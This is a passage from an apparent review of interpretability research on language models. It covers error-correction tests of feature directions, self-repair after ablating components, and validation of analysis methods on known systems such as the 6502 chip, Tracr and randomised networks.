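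They worked mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B and 30 prompts of five tokens each. At layer 2, they gradually turned the last token's activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant. They then measured how far the residual stream had moved by the second-to-last layer. For each pair of directions, they set a threshold at half the largest movement that the less responsive direction could produce. They took the angle at which the movement crossed this threshold as the edge of the plateau, and measured it for each direction alone and for mixtures of the two.

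The result for each pair is an exponent, p. Let x and y be the two components of the disturbance, each scaled so that the plateau ends at 1 when the other component is zero. The edge of the plateau for mixtures is then approximately

|x|^p + |y|^p = 1

If p is 2, this is a circle. Only the total length of the disturbance matters, by Pythagoras's theorem, so the pure directions have no advantage over their mixtures. As p rises, the circle bulges towards a square, where only the larger component matters. In an even mixture, x and y both equal s/√2, where s is the total size, and the plateau ends at

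s = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With a p of 2.42, the researchers had to push an even mixture about 6% further than they would have at p = 2, measured by the sine of the angle. Even with an infinite p, the figure would be only 41%.

If the later layers responded linearly to the disturbance, the squared movement would be a weighted sum of squares, and p would be exactly 2 for every pair. A linear response has at most as many independent directions of sensitivity as the residual stream has dimensions, so it can't favour a larger number of features over all their mixtures, as error correction in superposition would require.

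Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of direction that might be features with three kinds of control:

- Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".
- Sparse-autoencoder directions come from a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time.
- MELBO directions come from a search for whatever changes the later activations most.
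- The controls were random directions, the directions in which activations vary most (principal components), and average differences between randomly paired texts.

| Direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
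| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | under 1% |

The differences between random texts are the most useful control, because the researchers built them in the same way as the contrastive directions but without a shared concept. The gap between 2.42 and 2.05 is good evidence that the concept matters. The MELBO result is the weakest of the three, since its interval barely excludes 2. MELBO also searches for directions that strongly affect later layers, which is close to what the test measures.

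When the researchers gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when they varied the layers, texts, threshold and measure of change. It was also above 2 in five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B). They did not repeat the sparse-autoencoder and MELBO comparisons in those models.

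The method was tested on a small network that removes noise from its input and whose features are known. The network has 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Along the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the directions rotated away. For directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, p was between 2.3 and 2.6. The low values in language models could therefore mean that the contrastive directions only approximate the real features. But the small network uses an activation function that is nearly flat around zero, which suppresses small disturbances by design. The test therefore shows that the method can detect error correction, but it doesn't show that error correction is always the cause when p is above 2.

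### Other explanations for the plateaus

In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest possible exponent p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that a p above 2 seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

They offer other explanations for the plateaus. Training may simply have made the model robust to small changes, without any mechanism for handling interference. Or real activations may lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers may move disturbed activations back to it. That would still be a kind of error correction, but it wouldn't treat each feature as a fixed direction.

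A network can produce a high p without superposition. Suppose two features have one neuron each, ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(y − 0.5), and the plateau ends when the output has moved by 0.1. A disturbance along x alone has to reach 0.6 to end the plateau. An even mixture has to reach 0.81, or 35% further, which corresponds to a p of about 14. The thresholds alone cause this, since the two features never interfere. A p above 2 is thus evidence that a model applies something like a threshold to individual features, which is consistent with error correction in superposition but also with simpler arrangements.

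The argument about the number of directions has not been fully tested either. A response with p = 2 can't favour more features than there are dimensions, but the contrastive experiments used only 33 directions in a model with thousands of dimensions. Finding p above 2 for more directions than the model has dimensions would be much stronger evidence for superposition.

The theory of error correction led to a new measurement whose result could have contradicted the theory. Few borrowed concepts in interpretability have done as much. A test closer to the engineer's definition of error correction would disturb an activation and follow it from layer to layer, to see whether the model moves it back towards its original value or is merely unaffected by the disturbance. Models can also recover when researchers remove a whole component, but that may involve quite different mechanisms.

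### Whether a code needs a reader

The neuroscientist Romain Brette questioned the word "code" itself in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019). Neuroscientists often say that a neuron codes for a property when its firing varies with that property. Brette objected that a code needs a reader that can use it, and that the only such reader may be the experimenter, who can see both the stimulus and the firing. The rest of the brain has only the firing, and the same firing rate can occur with different stimuli in different circumstances.

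Some replies the journal published with the article defended the term. One defence is that later neurons can be the reader, so a claim about a code should include a claim about what those neurons do with it. Another is that describing a correlation between stimulus and firing is a useful first step, even if the brain never decodes the stimulus.

Brette's objection applies to artificial networks too. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights contains the AND of every pair of sparse features, in a form that a linear probe can read. The network was not trained to compute these combinations and no later layer uses them, so they serve as a code only for the researcher. Hänni and colleagues therefore advise caution about treating a successful probe as evidence that a model uses a feature.

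Coding theory fits better when a network has both a source of noise and a component that decodes the noisy signal. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, studied networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons in each layer. If 10% of the neurons drop out at each of 12 layers and the network has no redundancy, only about 28% of the original capacity remains at the end. With an ideal error-correcting code, 90% remains, because each layer can correct the errors before passing the signal on.

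Marshall and Kirchner trained a deep network to preserve its input under dropout, and the information did not decay exponentially. The later layers had to recover the input, so they decoded whatever code the network had learned. In an image network, stronger dropout also concentrated the activations' variation in fewer directions, which is a sign of redundancy. Marshall and Kirchner did not identify the learned code, but they suspect it is partly nonlinear.

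They also calculated the kind of capacity that is missing from the original channel picture. If S is the probability that a feature is absent and H is the number of bits in a feature's value, an ideal code needs

1 − S + [−S log₂ S − (1 − S) log₂(1 − S)] / H

dimensions per feature. For features that are absent 90% of the time and have 16-bit values, this gives 0.13, so 100 features would fit into 13 dimensions. The formula matched the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues fairly well, except where the networks settled into regular arrangements such as opposite pairs. But it assumes that each dimension carries as many bits as a feature's value, and nobody has shown that later layers of a language model can read activations that precisely.

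The contrastive directions in Gemma-2-9B come closer to meeting Brette's condition. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed activations towards the poor end of the wealth direction, the model wrote about poverty. When they pushed them along the gender direction, it wrote about a woman, and when they used a mixture of the two, it wrote about a homeless woman. The later layers therefore respond to these directions in a way that is consistent with the researchers' labels. They note, however, that such steering does not prove that a direction is one of the model's own features, since a direction that overlaps with several features could have the same effect.

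## Self-repair, redundancy and feedback

When researchers remove a component from a language model, components in later layers often change their outputs in ways that partly compensate, an effect called self-repair. Engineers have several ways to build a machine that keeps working after a part fails, and a network that used one of them would respond to the removal differently from a network that used another.

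### Spares, parallel parts and feedback

A standby spare, such as a hospital's emergency generator, does nothing until a detector finds that the main supply has failed. A standby spare in a neural network should likewise contribute almost nothing while the network is intact, stay inactive if an experimenter weakens the main part slightly, and switch on once the main part fails.

In active redundancy, several parts do the same job all the time, like the engines of an airliner. If one stops, the others can carry on unchanged, because together the parts had more capacity than the job needed. A language model's components add to one running sum, so if they are redundant in this way, removing one should lower the right token's score by that component's whole contribution, though the token may still score highest.

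Negative feedback measures the output, compares it with a target and acts against the difference, as a thermostat does. Suppose a disturbance would change the output by d, and the controller pushes back with L times the error e that remains. Then

e = d − L·e, so e = d / (1 + L)

With L = 9, a 10-degree disturbance leaves a 1-degree error. Because the controller measures the result, it counteracts disturbances from any source and in either direction.

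Feedforward compensation measures the disturbance instead of the result. A heating system with only an outdoor thermometer can respond to cold weather, but not to an open window. If a disturbance d is compensated with gain g, the correction is −g·d and the remaining error is (1 − g)·d.

### Backup heads and copy suppression

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Mary and John were at the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score. When the researchers replaced the output of all three with an average from sentences with unrelated names, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers" and suggested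 that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts.

Four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, although their name suggests they were on standby. The other four varied more. For example, two attended equally to both names, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

Compensation does not require dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then raised the score of the model's chosen token more than before, and late feed-forward layers reduced that score less than before. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost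 score.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained why some components lower the score of the word a model currently ranks highest. After "All's fair in love and", early components of GPT-2 Small predict a second "love". A head in a later layer detects this repetition, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

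If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the copy-suppression heads suppress it less. Two such heads account for 39% of the self-repair by later heads in the Mary-and-John task. Backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending less to a name when the name movers are copying it and more when the name movers are removed. The suppression heads can also compensate for each other, because a later one suppresses a word only if an earlier one hasn't already done so.

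### Partial, variable and partly arithmetic

Most of this evidence came from narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for many of them. They defined a head's direct effect as what it adds to the correct token's score without going through later components, and self-repair as the part of this effect that is not lost when the head is removed. Self-repair occurred in many later layers of every model, but it was usually partial. It also varied greatly from token to token for the same head, and sometimes the score rose above its original value.

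Some of this repair involves no other component. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation layer divides it by a smaller number and all the remaining scores grow. If the ratio of the old divisor to the new one is a, the correct token's score changes by

(a − 1) · score − a · direct effect

If the score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and a = 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% increase in the gain looks like a repair of nearly 40%. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

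They also traced repair to individual neurons. In one Llama model, the last-layer neuron that contributed most to the repair restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Many of these neurons had been partly cancelling the head's effect, and cancelled less after the ablation. Different neurons contributed to the repair on different prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a dedicated backup neuron.

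### Two heads and no fault detector

A small example, adapted from Rushing and Nanda, shows how repair can appear even though nothing has detected a fault. A first head adds 2 to the score of "Mary". A second head, in a later layer, takes the first head's output as input and adds −0.7 times that amount, or −1.4. Together they add 0.6. When an experimenter removes the first head, the second adds 0. The score falls by 0.6 instead of 2, so 70% of the first head's contribution seems to have been repaired.

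A true spare could produce the same measurement:

| Second head | Its output before | Its output after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the first | −1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Standby spare | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 |

In both cases the second head's output rises by 1.4 and the total falls by 0.6. But in the intact model, the second head opposes the first in one case and is idle in the other.

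An idle head is not necessarily a spare. Suppose its output is 1.4 − 0.7x, where x is the first head's contribution. At x = 2 the two terms cancel and the output is 0, and at x = 0 it is 1.4, as in the second row. To distinguish this head from a spare, an experimenter has to weaken the first head gradually. At x = 1 this head's output is 0.7, whereas a spare with a fault detector might still output 0.

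Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did a test of this kind. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers moved these neurons step by step from their normal activation (λ = 1) to the activation they have for a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much components in later layers contributed to the right answer. Most contributions followed a straight line:

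contribution = own + γλ

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, meaning the component opposed the main neurons' signal and helped more as that signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence against a switch, although so few points can't rule out a gentle curve. The proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about whole models, because the researchers selected components whose output weights favour or disfavour words like "true" and "false".

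In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads the method could be applied to showed a linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair in general is the release of existing opposition.

The straight line may also explain some of the variation between prompts. Zero is an arbitrary point on a neuron's activation scale, so setting the neuron to zero does not necessarily remove its signal. If a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, the neutral value is 3. Setting it to 0 corresponds to λ = −1.5, a stronger push towards "false" than the false statement gives. For a pair with activations of 3 and −1, zero corresponds to λ = −0.5. The same ablation therefore removes very different amounts of signal from different prompts.

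Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe the backup heads in the name task as dormant. They measured the effect of removing each head, once with and once without the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. The ranking placed a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. These results show that some heads matter much more after an ablation, but not that a switch turns them on, since an idle counterweight would give the same result.

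### How much gets repaired

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each source contributed to repair in the name task. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL caused 0.97 points of repair in the difference between the two names' scores. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 points, changes in all other components for 0.51, and normalisation for nearly all of the rest.

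They then removed similar contributions from six Pythia models trained on the same data. In a second run, they held the copy-suppression heads and the most helpful backup heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the removal.

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Fall in the score difference | Fall with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
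| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

A negative fall means that the preference for the right name grew. In the two smallest models, the repair was complete and disappeared almost entirely when the heads could not respond, so those heads produced nearly all of it. The three largest models repaired much less. Their responding heads still helped, but when they could not respond, the loss exceeded the contribution removed, probably because the ablation also disrupted other components.

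The counterweight account explains part of this trend, because an opposing head that weakens can restore only as much as it was subtracting. Copy suppression amounted to about 1.1 points in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. In the four smaller models, the preference for the right name overshot its final value in the middle layers and then fell, so the suppression heads had an excess to correct. The two largest models showed no overshoot.

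These figures are a problem for Maitra's electrical analogy, which compares self-repair to current moving to another branch after one is cut. Kirchhoff's current law states that the total current flowing into a junction equals the total flowing out. But the amount of repair varies from about a third of the lost contribution to more than all of it, so there is no sign of a conserved quantity. The law also doesn't predict that current will move to the other branch. If two 10-ohm resistors are connected in parallel to a 10-volt battery, each carries 1 amp. If one is cut, the other still carries 1 amp, which is consistent with the law.

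### Feedback and feedforward compensation

The "negative-feedback" effect that McGrath and colleagues attribute to the late feed-forward layers is not feedback in the engineering sense, because feedback requires a loop. While a transformer processes a text, information flows from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing layer 20 computes can reach layer 18, even at the next token. The mouse's two hemispheres, by contrast, exchange signals continually, so each can correct the other.

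The opposing components in a transformer perform feedforward compensation by reading an earlier contribution from the residual stream and subtracting part of it. Attention heads can do this too, and the similar name of the feed-forward layers is a coincidence. A component can't respond to anything that happens in later layers, which fits McGrath and colleagues' observation that ablations in the last few layers have little effect beyond the direct one.

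Compensation also occurs without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream during normal processing. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced the output, the opposition weakened roughly in proportion. When they removed the output completely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing layer. The next layer may be acting as a backup, but the same result would appear if it always made its own contribution in that direction and also cancelled a fixed fraction of the previous layer's output.

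A layer cancelled some of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output almost completely and reinforced others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda created an artificial loop by tripling the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium and adding it to the same head's input, and the head's contribution shrank. They suggest that many heads perform a task only if an earlier head hasn't already done it. A later head would then do the task when the earlier one is missing, which would produce repair without any loop. However, they add that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to get repaired.

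Text generation involves a real feedback loop, because each new token becomes part of the model's next input. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) disturbed this process by adding an unrelated feature to the residual stream at every token. In one example, they added a feature representing body positions while Llama-3.3-70B was explaining probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, mostly on topic. Llama-3.3-70B restarted successfully in 3.8% of 4,877 disturbed responses, while four smaller models did so in less than 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 responses generated without the disturbance.

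To test whether the text itself triggers the restart, the researchers gave an undisturbed model the beginning of an off-topic answer. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the disturbed model did from the same kind of beginning. The model was therefore reacting to an error in its own output, as a feedback controller does, although it missed most errors. The text does not fully explain what followed, because the disturbed model stayed on the subject better after a natural restart than after an equally long on-topic passage that the researchers supplied.

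### Whether "repair" implies a purpose

Nothing removes components from a model while it is in use, and without dropout nothing deliberately removes them during training either. Calling compensation "repair" nonetheless suggests that models have it because they sometimes lose components. McGrath and colleagues point out that protecting against such losses looks like a waste of parameters.

Many of the mechanisms behind self-repair have other uses. Copy suppression prevents unwanted repetition, and normalisation controls the size of activations. Wang and colleagues doubted that training would select perfectly redundant parts, and noted that heads with different roles across all text can look interchangeable on one narrow task. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but came to think that much of it might be a by-product.

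One reply is that training may favour robustness to disturbances inside the network. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which would act as a natural form of dropout and favour models that can work without that component. Interference between features could create a similar pressure. If the robustness argument is right, models trained with more internal noise should compensate more. The little evidence available is mixed. GPT-2, which was trained with dropout, has backup heads but lacks the opposition between neighbouring layers. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) instead links the emergence of compensation in small models to hierarchical structure in the training data. Training otherwise identical models with different amounts of internal noise would test the robustness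 argument more directly.

### Consequences for ablation experiments

Whatever its origin, compensation can make an ablation understate a component's importance. Someone who removed GPT-2 Small's name movers and saw a 5% change might conclude that they hardly matter. The backup heads are just as easy to miss, since removing them alone has little effect. When Gong and colleagues removed both groups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

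Gradient-based methods, which estimate importance from the effect of very small changes, have a related weakness that *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls attention self-repair. Suppose a head gives 49.5% of its attention to each of two tokens with the same content. If one token loses its share, the softmax shifts nearly all of it to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. Each token then seems unimportant, although the head needs one of them.

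Rushing and Nanda think that most searches for a task's main components will still find them despite these problems, because repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. Searches are more likely to misjudge borderline components. They recommend holding normalisation fixed during an ablation and not replacing a component's output with zeros, which changes the length of the residual stream most. Holding later components at their original outputs, as Gupta and colleagues did, separates a component's own contribution from the later components' response to its removal.

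The same caution applies to compressing models. When Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest Pythia model, the heads' contribution fell by 1.70 points but the score difference fell by only 0.54. With a more careful rounding method, 55% of the damage reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest, so a compression method that seems harmless in a small model may harm a large one.

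## Engineering-style analysis tried on systems already understood

Researchers may never find out that an ablation has misled them, because nobody knows in advance how a language model works. Some have therefore tried their methods on systems whose workings are already known, including a video-game chip and small networks built to run a chosen algorithm.

### A radio in a biology laboratory

The idea began partly as a joke. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined biologists using their usual methods on a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory finds that the music stops without a certain long, extendable object and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds that the radio plays without this object but needs one made of graphite. The two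 sides argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object the radio uses. (Both are presumably aerials.)

These findings are correct and would help if a part had burnt out and changed colour, but not if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because neither the parts' appearance nor their connections would reveal the fault. Lazebnik thought engineers did better because of their language. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols, gives a value for each part and lets the reader recognise familiar modules such as amplifiers. Biologists drew arrows between proteins and wrote of "a balance" between them, which predicted very little. Lazebnik answered the objection that cells are too complex for this approach by arguing that a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to work on a complicated one. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) later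 retold the argument for neuroscientists.

Lazebnik's argument also leaves out an advantage engineers have with a radio, which is that it makes sense to look for amplifiers and tuned circuits because other engineers built it from them. Nobody assembled a trained neural network from such modules, and describing it in engineering terms doesn't mean it contains them.

### Three games on a simulated chip

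In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the experiment on a real device, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical one. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing.

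Computer science students learn a good explanation of how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded signals switch on other modules. One module might add the numbers in two registers, which are small storage locations inside the chip. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

The researchers imitated a lesion study by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

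| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors. The transistors among the 186 that a neuroscientist might call "Donkey Kong transistors" perform general operations that any game can use. For example, if a fault makes an adder always carry a 1 into the next column, a game will still start as long as the few sums it computes during startup happen to need that carry. With a different set of games, different transistors would look specialised.

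Jonas and Kording plotted tuning curves by counting each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and comparing the spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single peak like that of a cell in the visual system. None of the five transistors they show is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arises because different stages of a game use different instructions and different colours.

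Jonas and Kording also averaged the transistor switching over regions of the chip, much as an electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons. The power of the averaged signal fell with frequency, roughly as a power law, and each region had its own rhythms. Neuroscientists often take such a power law as a sign that a system is at a critical point, and treat rhythms as clues to how brain regions communicate. In the chip, the particular frequencies were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording comment that modelling the processor as a set of coupled oscillators would make little sense.

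Dimension reduction came closest to describing how the chip works. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, the method that separated the fine-texture and smooth-texture inputs of the high-low frequency detectors. They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and compared these with 25 known signals. One component followed the chip's clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. All three signals matter to the chip, but a clock only determines when each step happens, so finding it doesn't show what the steps compute.

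The study's analyses therefore failed in two ways. The tuning curves and game-specific transistors suggested functions that do not exist, and the six components identified real signals without explaining the computation. Better statistics might have removed some of the false functions but would have done little to explain the computation.

### Objections to the chip study

One objection is that a chip is not a brain, which Jonas and Kording accept. Brains are noisy, slow and highly parallel, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Brains also contain much redundancy, whereas 44% of the chip's transistors were essential to every game, so lesions may have quite different effects in the two systems. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and the experimenter has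 complete access to it. This is a good answer to complaints about noise or missing data, but it is less convincing for tuning curves. They concede that tuning curves may suit the brain better if brain areas are more modular, though they doubt that this is the case.

Another objection is that better experiments were possible. A game mixes many operations, and the lesions would have been much easier to interpret if the chip had run a program that only added numbers. Jonas and Kording agree, and add that someone who already suspected the chip contained adders could have searched for them. They left out custom programs because neuroscientists can't make an animal perform a single elementary computation. Researchers can come much closer to doing this with artificial networks, as they did in the studies of modular addition. The microprocessor study is therefore a fair test of routine methods applied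 to complicated behaviour, but it doesn't test everything an investigator with a good hypothesis could do.

We also can't estimate from this study how often these methods go wrong, because it covers one chip, shows selected examples and has no numerical score for understanding. Estimating an error rate would require testing the methods on many systems that are already understood.

### Networks with a planted algorithm

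Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, provided a way to make such systems. Tracr is a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of its examples computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", a feed-forward layer first marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0:

1, 0, 0, 1

An attention head then gives equal scores to all the tokens up to the current one, which produces the running averages

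1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2

From the program, we can see that the head averages to compute a proportion, not to smooth. Anyone who calls attention a low-pass filter could still apply the name to this head because it averages.

Compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own directions, perpendicular to those of the other variables, so there is no superposition. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic versions by training transformers to imitate known algorithms part by part. During training, they replaced an activation in the network and the corresponding value in the algorithm with those from another input, and rewarded the network when its output changed in the same way as the algorithm's. They also replaced activations in parts of the network that should play no role, and penalised any change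 in the output. The collection has 86 networks, one of which performs a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task.

Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could compare automatic methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. On 16 of the networks, a method that tests connections by intervening on them clearly outperformed one that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier tests had left this difference uncertain. A fast gradient-based method did poorly, but a refined version was competitive with the best.

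The benchmark's networks are still easier to analyse than a language model. Each performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition. Training also penalises influence from outside the planted circuit, which discourages the backup and counteracting components that make ablations hard to interpret in ordinary models.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how circuits are scored, using ten of these networks and four tasks in ordinary language models. The usual score, called faithfulness, measures how close the output stays to the original when the activations outside the circuit are replaced. The researchers swapped some components of known circuits for others, keeping the size constant. They then checked whether the circuit that more often gave the same answers as the full model on new prompts also received the higher score.

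When activations were replaced with those from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits above the better one in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs in the language models and 0.7% to 16.3% in the planted networks. Replacing activations with zeros made wrong rankings much more likely. In a task about comparing years, it raised the error rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuits wrongly ranked higher matched the full model's answers 26 percentage points less often on average. Among circuits found by four automatic methods in the language models, the score ranked the worse one higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even with replacements from other prompts.

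Some disagreement between the score and the check is expected, because the score compares probabilities while the check compares answers. The check also replaces activations outside the circuit. But when Geng and colleagues restored selected original signals in 100 persistent cases, the wrong preference reversed in 96. The replacements had changed the inputs to the components under study, so the score partly measured how well a circuit worked on unusual inputs.

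A laxer test can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of the selected components, including ones the discovery method never identified. The circuit can then perform well by using connections outside the explanation.

### Random networks as controls

A planted algorithm tests whether a method finds what is there, and researchers can check for false positives by running the method on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Standard software reported brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. Comparing six components with 25 unrelated signals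 takes 150 tests, which produce seven or eight false positives on average at the usual 5% threshold.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a language model whose weights are random. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removed the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on information about the words in the review.

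In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. A language model then wrote a description of each feature from example texts, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted which words activated the feature.

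In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while in the smallest models the gap was larger. The scores fell nearly to chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network still gives the word "river" a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it, and the description "active on the word river" is accurate even though it doesn't reflect anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that didn't show up in the scores. In later layers, features in trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few.

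*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the types recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. The features were crowded enough to interfere with one another, by about √(20/100), or 0.45, but TopK still recovered 99.9% of them when all were equally common.

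On activations from real language models, autoencoders with some random parts scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. For targeted edits of the models' knowledge, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

One of these baselines is only partly random, however, because each feature direction can move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at or above 0.8. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, whereas two random directions in the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only 0.02. The baseline can therefore learn a lot, which makes its good scores weaker evidence against autoencoders than the results with planted features.

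The right control depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered, and shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could have succeeded by itself. *MechRL* (2026) compares circuits with random sets of connections of the same size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used differences between random texts as a control for error correction. A random network would have been too weak a control for the peaks in the spectra of number embeddings, because it would lack the peaks that come from how often each number occurs. Fu and colleagues therefore scrambled the numbers without changing how often each one occurs.

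Controls of this kind need not take much computation. The probability that a trained network scores higher than each of 20 randomised ones by chance is at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

### Many explanations for one network

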